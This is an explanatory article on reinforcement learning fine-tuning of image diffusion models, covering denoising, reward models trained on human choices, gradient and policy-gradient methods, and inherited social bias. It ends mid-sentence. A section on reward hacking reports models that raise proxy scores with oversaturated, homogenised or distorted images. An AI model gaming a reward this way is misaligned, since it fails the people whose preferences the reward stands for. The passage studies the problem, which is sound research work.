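# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of image diffusion models: human preference, inherited bias and the early denoising steps

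## How a diffusion model makes an image and what its training data teaches it

A diffusion model is a neural network that starts with random noise and removes it a little at a time, over a few dozen steps, until it has an image that roughly matches a text prompt. Nearly all of this ability comes from one long round of training, in which the network learns to imitate captioned images, most of them from the web. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round. It scores each finished image, usually with another network trained on people's choices between pictures, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring images come up more often. Researchers began applying it to diffusion models in 2023, hoping for pictures that people like better and that match the prompt more closely, and some have since used it to try to reduce social bias. What it can change depends a good deal on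 how the first round works and on when each part of an image forms during generation.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Much of the later work builds on a recipe from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts by spoiling good images. Take a photograph $x_0$ and mix it with random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$:

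$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises from 1 to $T$, so $x_1$ is a slightly noisy version of the photograph and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. Ho and colleagues set $T$ to 1000, with a schedule that leaves less than one per cent of the photograph's amplitude in $x_T$. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ (and the caption, in a text-to-image model) and predicts the added noise, $\varepsilon$. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and $\varepsilon$. Each repetition uses a random image, a random $t$ and fresh noise.

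Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws pure noise $x_T$, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, subtracts a fraction of that estimate, rescales, adds a little fresh noise and starts again from the result. Each of these updates is a denoising step, or timestep. In the notation of Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, one step is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution:

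$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of getting $x_{t-1}$, the slightly cleaner image, given the current noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt $c$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training changes. On the right, $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian, or bell curve, and $\mu_\theta$ is its centre, which the sampler computes from the network's noise prediction. The size of the fresh noise is $\sigma_t$, usually a fixed setting, and the identity matrix $I$ means that the noise is independent for each pixel. Because the distribution is Gaussian, a short formula gives the probability of any particular step, which the reinforcement learning methods of 2023 depend on.

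The sequence from $x_T$ down to $x_0$ is called a trajectory. A model trained with a thousand noise levels usually makes a picture in 10 to 50 steps, because samplers can skip most of the levels.

Many of the strongest recent generators are flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. Leading systems use a type called rectified flow, according to *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026). Training draws a straight line from a sample of noise to a photograph, picks a point on it, and has the network predict the velocity (direction and speed) at that point. Lines to many different photographs pass near the same point, so the best possible prediction is their average velocity, as *LiFT* (2026) explains. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity in short steps. It normally adds no randomness,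 so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same image. This poses a difficulty for reinforcement learning, which learns by trying variations. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats flow and diffusion models as different descriptions of the same gradual change from a distribution of noise to a distribution of images.

Papers number the steps in opposite directions, so their results are easy to misread. Ho and colleagues count down from noise at $t=T$ to the image at $t=0$, and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a flow model, from 1 to 0. *LiFT* and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) put noise at 0 and the image at 1. Barceló and colleagues use both directions at once, since their state $s_0$ is the noisy image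 $x_T$. It is safer to go by order in time. Early steps come first in sampling, when the image is mostly noise, and late steps come last, when it is nearly finished. In the formulas above, an early step has a large $t$.

### The clean-image estimate

A network that can estimate the noise in $x_t$ can also be used to guess the finished picture. Rearranging the mixing formula gives

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

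where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise. This is the clean-image estimate. For a flow model with noise at $t=1$, subtracting $t$ times the predicted velocity from $x_t$ does the same job. The estimate costs next to nothing, because the sampler has already run the network at that step, and several later methods lean on it to score an image before it is finished.

At early steps, the network's prediction of the clean image is a blur. A network that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average of all the possible answers, and nearly pure noise is compatible with an enormous number of pictures. If the prompt is "a dog in a park", the dog may stand on the left or the right and be black or tan, and the average over all of these is a greenish haze with a smudge in it. Lai and colleagues explain that, by Tweedie's formula, the ideal denoiser returns exactly this average,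 with each plausible clean image weighted by its probability given $x_t$. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the same blurring in variational autoencoders, an older family of generators whose squared-error loss pulls pixels towards their mean.

*Exact Posterior Score Estimation for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), a paper on restoring damaged photographs, tested the averaging claim directly by comparing a single prediction at very high noise with the pixel-wise mean of ten complete samples, each of which took 100 steps. The single prediction achieved most of the improvement that averaging brings on standard fidelity measures, with a thousandth of the computation. The images were only 64 pixels across, and a damaged photograph narrows the possibilities far more than a prompt does, so the blur should if anything be worse in text-to-image models.

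The network can hold information about the final picture while its clean-image estimate is still a blur. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, examined Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used open text-to-image model. At the first step, its estimate gave no visual clue to the final scene. They then used a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a network's internal activations into recognisable concepts) to predict where each object named in the prompt would end up. The predicted outlines overlapped the real ones with a score of about 0.26, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is a perfect match, so the predictions were crude but well above zero. This is not very surprising, because the sampler they used normally adds no fresh noise, so the starting static and the prompt together already determine the result.

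### Layout settles early, texture late

The order in which an image takes shape follows from a fact about photographs. Most of the variation in a photograph is in large, smooth patterns (sky above, ground below, a dark shape in the middle) and comparatively little is in fine detail. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale. Savani and colleagues write the ratio of signal to noise, for a flow model with noise at $t=1$, as

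$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

where $k$ is spatial frequency, low for broad shapes and high for fine texture, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly an image's energy falls off with frequency. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, a common figure for photographs, and choose units so that a broad shape of frequency 1 equals the noise at $t=0.5$, halfway through. A texture ten times finer draws level only at $t\approx0.09$, when sampling is over nine-tenths done. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) makes the same point from the other end: when noise goes into an image, the high frequencies are the first to suffer and the low ones last longer.

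This accounts for broad shapes and fine texture. It explains content less well, such as whether the picture shows a leopard or a wolf. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) made the best-known measurement of content in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand classes, added noise up to some step $t$, and used a diffusion model to turn the noisy images back into clean ones. If a feature survives this process, the noisy image at $t$ still determined it. To measure survival, they ran the original and new images through an image classifier and compared its activations layer by layer, over 10,000 images. The classifier's first layers respond to local detail and its last layers to the class.

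With a little noise, only details changed. Around $t\approx T/2$, similarity at the classifier's output dropped sharply, which means that the new image usually belonged to a different class. Similarity in the first layers declined smoothly over the whole range. Sampling therefore fixes the image's class within a fairly narrow stretch near the middle of the schedule, while small details keep changing until the end. The same pattern appears in a mathematical model of data in which a class generates parts and parts generate smaller parts. In that model, the class undergoes a true phase transition, an abrupt change at a critical noise level.

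Some fine detail can evidently settle early, which complicates the usual account that coarse features form first and fine ones last. Sclocchi and colleagues found that new images generated beyond the transition reused small pieces of the old ones, such as a jaguar with the paws and ears of the dog it replaced and a sofa whose armrests had the shape of a car's headlights. This contradicts Ho and colleagues' earlier observation that after heavy noise "only large scale features are preserved". The later measurement is stronger evidence, because the earlier observation came from looking at individual pictures in a dataset of celebrity faces, where the class cannot change. It seems safe to say that the main content of an image is settled well before the end and that late steps cannot change it.

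Experiments on text-to-image models show a similar pattern, but at different steps. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, ran the same round trip on images of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 500 steps, where step 500 is pure noise. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, labelled the results. Agreement with the original background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490, agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between 470 and 490, and agreement on colour fell more gradually between 450 and 470. These changes all occur in the first tenth of sampling, far earlier than the ImageNet transition. A fixed prompt, a different model and a different noise schedule could each move the window, so no single step number marks the boundary between early and late steps.

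Li and Chen also generated 200 portraits of a laboratory technician, this time on a scale of 100 steps. Agreement on perceived gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between steps 80 and 84. The experiment is small and covers only one occupation, and CLIP's labels may be biased. Still, if about four early steps largely determine whether a portrait shows a man or a woman, training that never reaches those steps is unlikely to change the gender balance.

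Tinaz and colleagues also changed the model's activations directly. Early in sampling, they could place a bee, a book or a dog in a chosen quarter of the image. Halfway through, the same intervention no longer moved objects, and in one case it turned a teacup into a book in the same position. At that stage, however, they could give the image a cartoon style without changing its layout. Near the end, their interventions produced only small changes in texture. They tested one model but expect others to behave similarly, because they think the denoising objective matters more here than the network's design.

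### What imitation does and does not teach

The training loss measures only the difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. It has no term for what people prefer, whether a viewer would agree that the image matches the prompt, or fairness. A dull snapshot therefore counts as much as a fine photograph, and a caption that names half of what is in the picture counts as much as a careful one. Human judgement affects training only through the choice of images.

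What the loss does push towards is matching frequencies. Ho and colleagues derive it from a bound on the likelihood of the data, the probability that the model assigns to the training images. A model scores best on likelihood when its own distribution of images equals the distribution it trained on. An invented case shows how this works. Say 70 of every 100 web photographs with the caption "a chief executive" show a man, and let $p$ be the share of men among the model's images for that prompt. The average loss on this one feature is

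$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

and it is lowest, at about 0.61, when $p$ is exactly 0.7. A model that split its images evenly would score 0.69, which is worse. So the objective actively penalises balance wherever the data lack it. It penalises exaggeration too, since $p=0.9$ gives 0.76.

In practice, a diffusion model reproduces the frequencies in its training data only approximately, for two reasons. First, the loss that Ho and colleagues recommend drops the exact bound's weights on different noise levels because this produces better images. A perfect network would minimise either version, but a real one has limited capacity and will fit some noise levels better than others. Second, most text-to-image systems use guidance, which means they run the network with and without the prompt at every step and exaggerate the difference so that the image matches the prompt more closely. The output then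 no longer follows the learned frequencies exactly, and a skew in the data can become larger or smaller in the images.

Ho and colleagues warned in 2020 that generative models reflect the biases of their datasets, that these biases are hard to remove when software collects the images automatically, and that generated images could reinforce them as they spread across the internet. Since 2023, audits have measured such biases in released models.

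### Policy, reward and trajectory

Reinforcement learning can train a model on a judgement that the imitation loss leaves out. Its basic terms can be explained with the example of a cook making soup for a guest. At every moment, the cook looks at the state of the pot and chooses an action, such as adding salt, turning down the heat or waiting. The policy is how likely the cook is to choose each action in each state. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from cold water to full bowl. The reward is the mark out of ten that the guest gives the soup after tasting it at the end. Learning means changing the policy so that the average reward goes up.

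Barceló and colleagues describe image generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the noisy image $x_t$, together with the prompt $c$ and the step number, and the action is producing $x_{t-1}$. The policy is the Gaussian step $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$, so changing the policy means changing the weights $\theta$. In the basic version the reward is terminal, meaning that only the finished image $x_0$ is scored and every earlier step gets zero. If an image takes fifty steps, its single score doesn't show which of them went wrong.

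## 2023: learning from human choices between images

A fine-tuning run can require rewards for more than a hundred thousand images, too many for people to score one by one. In 2023, several groups therefore collected human judgements once and trained a network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score any number of new images.

### From choices to scores

Few people can mark pictures out of ten and hold the same standard all day. It is easier to say which of two pictures is better, so most of these datasets consist of choices between images from the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical tool for ranking, turns the choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

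$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_w)-r(c,x_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_w$ is the winning image, $x_l$ the losing one, $c$ the prompt and $r$ the score from the reward model. The training loss is $-\log P$, which is small when the reward model gives the winner a clearly higher score.

Suppose the network scores two pictures of a dog in a park at 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(0.8)\approx0.69$. If the person chooses the first, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses the second, the loss is 1.17 and the correction is more than twice as strong, in the other direction. The loss depends only on the gap, and people never compared images across prompts, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would change nothing. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean "good"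 in itself.

### What the annotators were told

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion, with four to nine images for each. Annotators from a labelling company rated every image from 1 to 7 for its match to the text, its fidelity and its overall quality, and ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies or violence. They then ranked the images, which yielded 136,892 comparison pairs from 8,878 prompts. The written instructions defined fidelity as depicting things correctly; for example, Spider-Man has two legs, and people do not eat noodles with their hands. When the criteria conflicted, fidelity and harmlessness usually took priority over the match to the text, unless the image that matched better was only slightly worse on the other two.

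The Human Preference Score (HPS) began with about 25,000 choices by users of the chat platform Discord. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, who made 798,090 choices among 433,760 images from nine generators and a collection of real photographs. Here too the guidelines put quality first. Contractors were to choose a clean, attractive image over a badly distorted one even if the distorted one matched the prompt better, and to decide by the prompt only when two images looked about equally good. For "a cat with two horns on its head", the guidelines ranked a clean image of a cat with elf ears above a blurry, malformed one.

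In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gave people no criteria for choosing between images. They built a free web application in which users typed their own prompts, saw two images and clicked on the one they liked or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and the user chose again. The version of the dataset used for training had 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The resulting reward model, PickScore, sometimes scored the prettier image higher than the one that followed the prompt, so this tendency cannot come only from instructions given to annotators.

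PickScore and HPS v2 are versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, trained further on human choices. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a similar network. ImageReward and PickScore predict people's choices about as accurately as other people do. ImageReward picked the same image as the annotators in 65.1% of test pairs, while two annotators agreed with each other in only 65.3%. PickScore reached 70.5% on its own test set, against 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted.

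HPS v2 scored higher, at 83.3% on its own test set, but many of those pairs compared an image from a weak generator with one from a strong generator. On ImageReward's test set, where all the images came from Stable Diffusion, it scored 65.7%. Fine-tuning resembles this harder case, since all the images come from one model. A reward model used for fine-tuning will therefore disagree with an individual person's choice about one time in three.

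All three were still in use in late 2026, although *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls them classical and notes that newer reward models build on large multimodal models. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the anonymous user labels in Pick-a-Pic to learn separate preferences for 631 people.

### Reweighting the imitation loss

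The simplest way to use a score is to keep the imitation training from before and let good images count for more. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, did this in February 2023, before the large sets of choices existed. They generated 27,528 images for plain prompts about number, colour and background ("two green dogs on the table") and asked labellers whether each one matched, good or bad. A small network learned to predict the answers from CLIP's description of the image and prompt. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on

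$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(c,x)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]$$

In practice, the denoising loss replaces $-\log p_\theta$, which cannot be computed exactly for a diffusion model. The first term trains the model to imitate its own images, each weighted by its reward. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, trains it on ordinary web images to keep it from drifting.

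Fine-tuning improved the match to the prompt considerably. On half of the test comparisons, at least seven of nine raters thought the tuned model followed the prompt better. But image quality fell. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs, rose from 14.0 to 16.8, and to 21.0 when the web images were left out of training. Some pictures were oversaturated, and some prompts gave less varied results. Lee and colleagues also used the reward model without fine-tuning the image model, by generating sixteen images and keeping the four with the highest scores. This improved the match to the prompt with no loss of quality, so the loss seems to have come more from the fine-tuning than from the reward model's scores.

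Xu and colleagues later ran reward-weighted training on prompts from real users, with ImageReward as the scorer. The fine-tuned model won only 39.5% of comparisons with the original. They attributed this to the weights, which lie between 0 and 1. A bad image with a weight of 0.1 still trains the model to produce similar images, though weakly, and nothing in the loss trains the model to avoid them.

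### Following the gradient of the reward

A reward model is a neural network, so it is possible to calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, extends this calculation through the denoising steps to the weights of the diffusion model. Each image then provides a detailed direction for improvement, whereas reweighting uses only one number per image. This made learning much faster than with reweighting, and also faster than with the policy-gradient methods of the same year.

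The first method of this kind was Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), from the ImageReward paper. Xu and colleagues scored the model's estimate of the clean image at each of 40 denoising steps. Up to step 15, the estimates were blurry and all scored badly. Between steps 15 and 30 the better images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores separated clearly. ReFL therefore runs the sampler without tracking gradients until a random step among the last ten, then estimates the clean image directly, scores it and trains the model on that step alone. The tuned model won 58.8% of comparisons with the original on real users' prompts.

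In September and October 2023, two groups tried to send the reward gradient through the whole denoising trajectory, and both first had to deal with the memory this needs. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp.

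Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer, and a fifty-step trajectory runs the whole network fifty times. By Prabhudesai and colleagues' figures, training Stable Diffusion on one image at one step takes about 20 gigabytes, so fifty steps would take about a terabyte. Two standard tricks bring this down:

- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains small extra matrices beside them. This meant 800,000 trainable numbers in place of 800 million, and it halved the memory to about 500 gigabytes.
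- Gradient checkpointing throws away most of the intermediate results and computes them again when the backward pass needs them. DRaFT keeps only the noisy image at the start of each step. In AlignProp, checkpointing cut the memory to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor, and roughly doubled the computation.

Even after the memory problem was solved, training with the full gradient worked badly. AlignProp's first version collapsed within two passes through the training prompts and produced the same image for every prompt. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew very large as it passed through more steps. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by one factor per step, so if each factor enlarges it by just 10%, fifty steps make it 117 times as large. Limiting the gradient's size helped but did not fully solve the problem.

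Both groups therefore cut the backward pass short. DRaFT-K trains only the last $K$ steps. DRaFT-LV trains only the last one, but adds fresh noise to the finished image a couple of times and combines the gradients, so that each costly image gives a steadier signal. AlignProp draws the number of steps at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Their average HPS v2 scores, on a common scale, were:

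| Steps in the backward pass | DRaFT | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 | – |
| All 50 | 0.303 | – |
| Random, 0 to 50 | – | 0.330 |

DRaFT generally did better when the reward gradient was backpropagated through fewer denoising steps, whereas AlignProp did better with more. The experiments used different prompts, training lengths and versions of Stable Diffusion, so the table is not enough to determine which is better. AlignProp's one-step score is so far below DRaFT's that its one-step model may have needed more training. The evidence on ReFL also conflicts. Xu and colleagues chose a random late step because training only the last one had been unstable, but DRaFT-1, which trains only the last step, slightly outscored ReFL in Clark and colleagues' tests.

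### Training only the end of the trajectory

With the shortest truncations, the gradient reflects only how the last stretch of sampling affects the score, and by then the layout has settled. If the prompt asks for a cup to the left of a book and the cup has formed on the right, a small change to the last step can improve surface details such as the cup's glaze but can't move the cup. A short truncation also approximates the full calculation poorly. Clark and colleagues found that the one-step gradient was nearly at right angles to gradients through more than 30 steps.

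Training the last step also changes the early steps, because one set of weights serves them all. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching between the original and tuned weights partway through sampling. The tuned weights had to run for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to change the image much, and using them early helped. Content could improve too, and after a large run with DRaFT-LV, the model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, up from less than half the time. But these early changes are a side effect. Training doesn't compare different starts to see which leads to a better picture, so a fault in the layout goes away only if a change learned at the last step happens to help in the early ones.

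AlignProp trains the early steps, but rarely. If the number of trained steps is drawn uniformly between 0 and 50, nearly every update trains the last step and about one in fifty trains the first. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the tuned weights for ten steps at a time and found that the weights mainly affected content in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones. In their human comparison with ReFL, people preferred AlignProp 65% of the time for its match to the prompt and 71% of the time for image quality. If training earlier steps mainly improved layout, one might expect the larger gain to be in the match to the prompt.

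Later work supports the worry about layout more directly. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that an earlier workaround for the memory problem failed on rewards such as symmetry, which depends on the arrangement of the whole image. *ImageReFL* (2025) reports that most implementations still blocked gradients through the early steps. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) introduced a method that also trains the early steps. Without early-step training, its results resembled ReFL's, with less realism and more oversaturated colour.

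### Reward hacking

Oversaturated colour is a common sign of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the image for people. The gradient methods quickly led to reward hacking. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 animals, using scores from a network that rates images for beauty from 1 to 10 without taking the prompt as input. The images improved at first, then became near-identical while scoring highly. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the scorer's units did not prevent this, and a bonus for variety made the images overly stylised.

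Rewards learned from human choices introduced their own distortions. HPS v2 led to colourful, less photographic images, and models tuned on preference scores filled the picture with detail even when the prompt was for a simple drawing. High-frequency noise was most obvious with a reward for images that are hard to compress. In one example, an octopus dissolved into dense texture and grew extra arms. That reward directly favours fine detail, so it is weak evidence about human preference scores. The size of the gains is a better sign of trouble. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, the published generators without reward training scored from 0.236 to 0.279 on HPS v2. DRaFT-LV raised Stable Diffusion from 0.270 to 0.354, a gain almost twice the gap between the worst and best of those generators. Scores that high are well outside the range where the reward model had human choices to learn from.

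They also trained one model on PickScore and tested it on HPS v2. Its HPS v2 score rose by 0.018, compared with 0.077 for the same method trained on HPS v2. Both scorers are supposed to predict what people like, so much of the larger gain was probably specific to HPS v2, although the two scorers also learned from different people and prompts.

The usual explanation is direct access to the reward model's gradient, which points toward any pattern that raises the score, including patterns that no person would reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues name this as the main limitation of AlignProp, because following the gradient of an imperfect reward can lead away from the intended result. In one of DRaFT's side experiments, a model rewarded for pictures of mice that an image classifier labels as cats kept the shape of the mouse and gave it cat-like fur. The gradient cannot be the whole cause, because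 Lee and colleagues saw oversaturation and some loss of variety with plain reweighting. Access to the gradient seems to make an existing weakness much easier to exploit.

Clark and colleagues compared stopping early, adding a KL penalty (a cost for moving away from the base model's output distribution), and shrinking the LoRA weights after training. Shrinking the weights, which moves the tuned model back towards the original, worked best. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) found the same problem when a fast four-step generator was tuned directly on a reward. The tuning added severe artefacts that raised the reward, while the generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt names, fell from 0.73 to 0.62.

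### Training on the pairs themselves

Diffusion-DPO, also from 2023, adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for language models, to train diffusion models without a reward model. Lai and colleagues give three reasons to avoid the usual pipeline: it needs fresh samples for every update, it requires several large networks, and it optimises a proxy for human preference whose flaws training can exploit.

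DPO starts from a known result. If a model maximises a reward while paying a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the reward must equal $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\pi^*$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base model. One can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the score. The constant cancels, because both images come from the same prompt, and what remains is a loss on the model itself. For a diffusion model the probabilities of whole trajectories are out of reach, so Diffusion-DPO uses a bound on the loss and substitutes denoising errors, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. In the form that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, the loss for one pair at one noise level is

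$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[(\ell_\theta^{+}-\ell_{\text{ref}}^{+})-(\ell_\theta^{-}-\ell_{\text{ref}}^{-})\big]\Big)$$

where $\ell$ is the squared error in predicting the added noise, plus and minus mark the preferred and rejected images, $T$ is the number of steps and $\omega_t$ a weight for the noise level. Training adds noise to both images, up to a random $t$, and rewards the model for improving on the base model more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. The loss can also fall if the model merely gets worse at denoising the rejected image.

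Diffusion-DPO needs no sampling during training and no backward pass through a chain of steps, so memory does not prevent it from training the early steps. But the image pairs usually come from other models, and the noisy training images are finished images with noise added, which may differ from those the model produces when sampling. The variant D3PO takes the noisy images from the model's own trajectories, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). Diffusion-DPO also applies the same preference label at every noise level. If a person rejected an image for its smeared fingers, the loss penalizes its composition just as much.

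## 2023: denoising treated as a sequence of decisions

Reward-weighted training treats each image as a single decision, and doing this properly requires the exact probability of the finished image, which nobody can compute for a diffusion model. In May 2023, some months before DRaFT and AlignProp, two groups independently avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar method with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Both methods use the reward's value but not its gradient, so anything that returns a number can serve as the reward, even the size of a file.

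### Steps as decisions

Both papers describe image generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action. As before, the state $s_t=(c,t,x_t)$ holds the prompt, the step number and the noisy image, and the action $a_t=x_{t-1}$ is the next noisy image. Only the finished image receives a reward, $r(x_0,c)$. The policy is the Gaussian denoising step, and once it samples an action, the next state is fixed.

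Each trajectory begins with a prompt from the training list and a sample of pure noise. Many trajectories can end in the same image, so the probability of the image is an integral over all of them, which is hard to compute. The probability of a single denoising step, however, can be computed directly because the step is Gaussian.

### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the average score over prompts and trajectories. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory $(x_T,\dots,x_0)$:

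$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta(\tau\mid c)}\big[r(x_0,c)\big],\qquad p_\theta(\tau\mid c)=p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

Changing the weights doesn't change the score of any particular image. It changes only how often each trajectory occurs, so the gradient acts on $p_\theta(\tau\mid c)$ alone. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ turns the result back into an average over samples, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on $\theta$. This leaves

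$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\,(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_T)\big],\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

This is the classic policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE. For a Gaussian step each term has a simple form. If the sampler drew fresh noise $\varepsilon_t$, so that $x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta+\sigma_t\varepsilon_t$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\varepsilon_t$$

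The update moves the model's predicted mean at each denoising step towards the sample drawn there, in proportion to the final image's score. If noise that shifts a dark patch to the left tends to lead to higher-scoring images, the model gradually learns to put the patch there without that noise.

Learning therefore depends on fresh noise at every step, although people usually generate images without it. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, measured the effect of this mismatch. They ran DDPO with ImageReward as the reward on a base model that scored 0.32. The tuned model scored 0.92 when they sampled with noise and 0.84 without, so most of the gain carried over. Training with slightly more noise than standard raised the noise-free score to 0.92, but still more noise lowered it to 0.77.

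A plain score is a clumsy weight. If all images for a prompt score between 8 and 9, every update pulls the model strongly towards whatever it has just drawn, and the useful signal is in the small differences. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x_t,c,t)$, a typical score for the situation, so that only better-than-usual results get a positive weight. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. It then has no effect on the average gradient, because for any given state

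$$\int p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,dx_{t-1}=\nabla_\theta\!\int p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,dx_{t-1}=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, write out the full proof for diffusion models.

### Reusing samples, clipping and normalising

The formula holds only for trajectories from the current weights, so it strictly allows one update per round of new images. To get more out of each round, DDPO uses importance sampling. It weights each stored step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

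$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the sample. If the updated model would take a step twice as often, the step counts double. The ratios become unreliable once the two models differ much. DDPO therefore borrows the clipped objective from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO, a widely used training method. With $\hat A$ for the normalised reward, it maximises

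$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_t\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big]$$

Suppose an image scored well, so $\hat A$ is positive. As training makes its steps more likely, $\rho_t$ rises. Once $\rho_t$ passes $1+\epsilon$, the objective uses the clipped term, which is constant, so that step adds nothing to the gradient. If $\rho_t$ has instead fallen below $1-\epsilon$, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still raises the step's probability. For a low-scoring image, the gradient is zero below $1-\epsilon$ and still lowers the step's probability above $1+\epsilon$.

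Black and colleagues needed a limit of $\epsilon=0.0001$, which is very small compared with those used in other reinforcement learning tasks, and Fan and colleagues chose the same value. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025), which used this kind of training to make a generator faster, gives a plausible reason. All the steps share one set of weights, so a single update shifts the probability of every step at once.

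The last ingredient is normalisation. DDPO keeps a running mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ of the scores for each prompt, and uses

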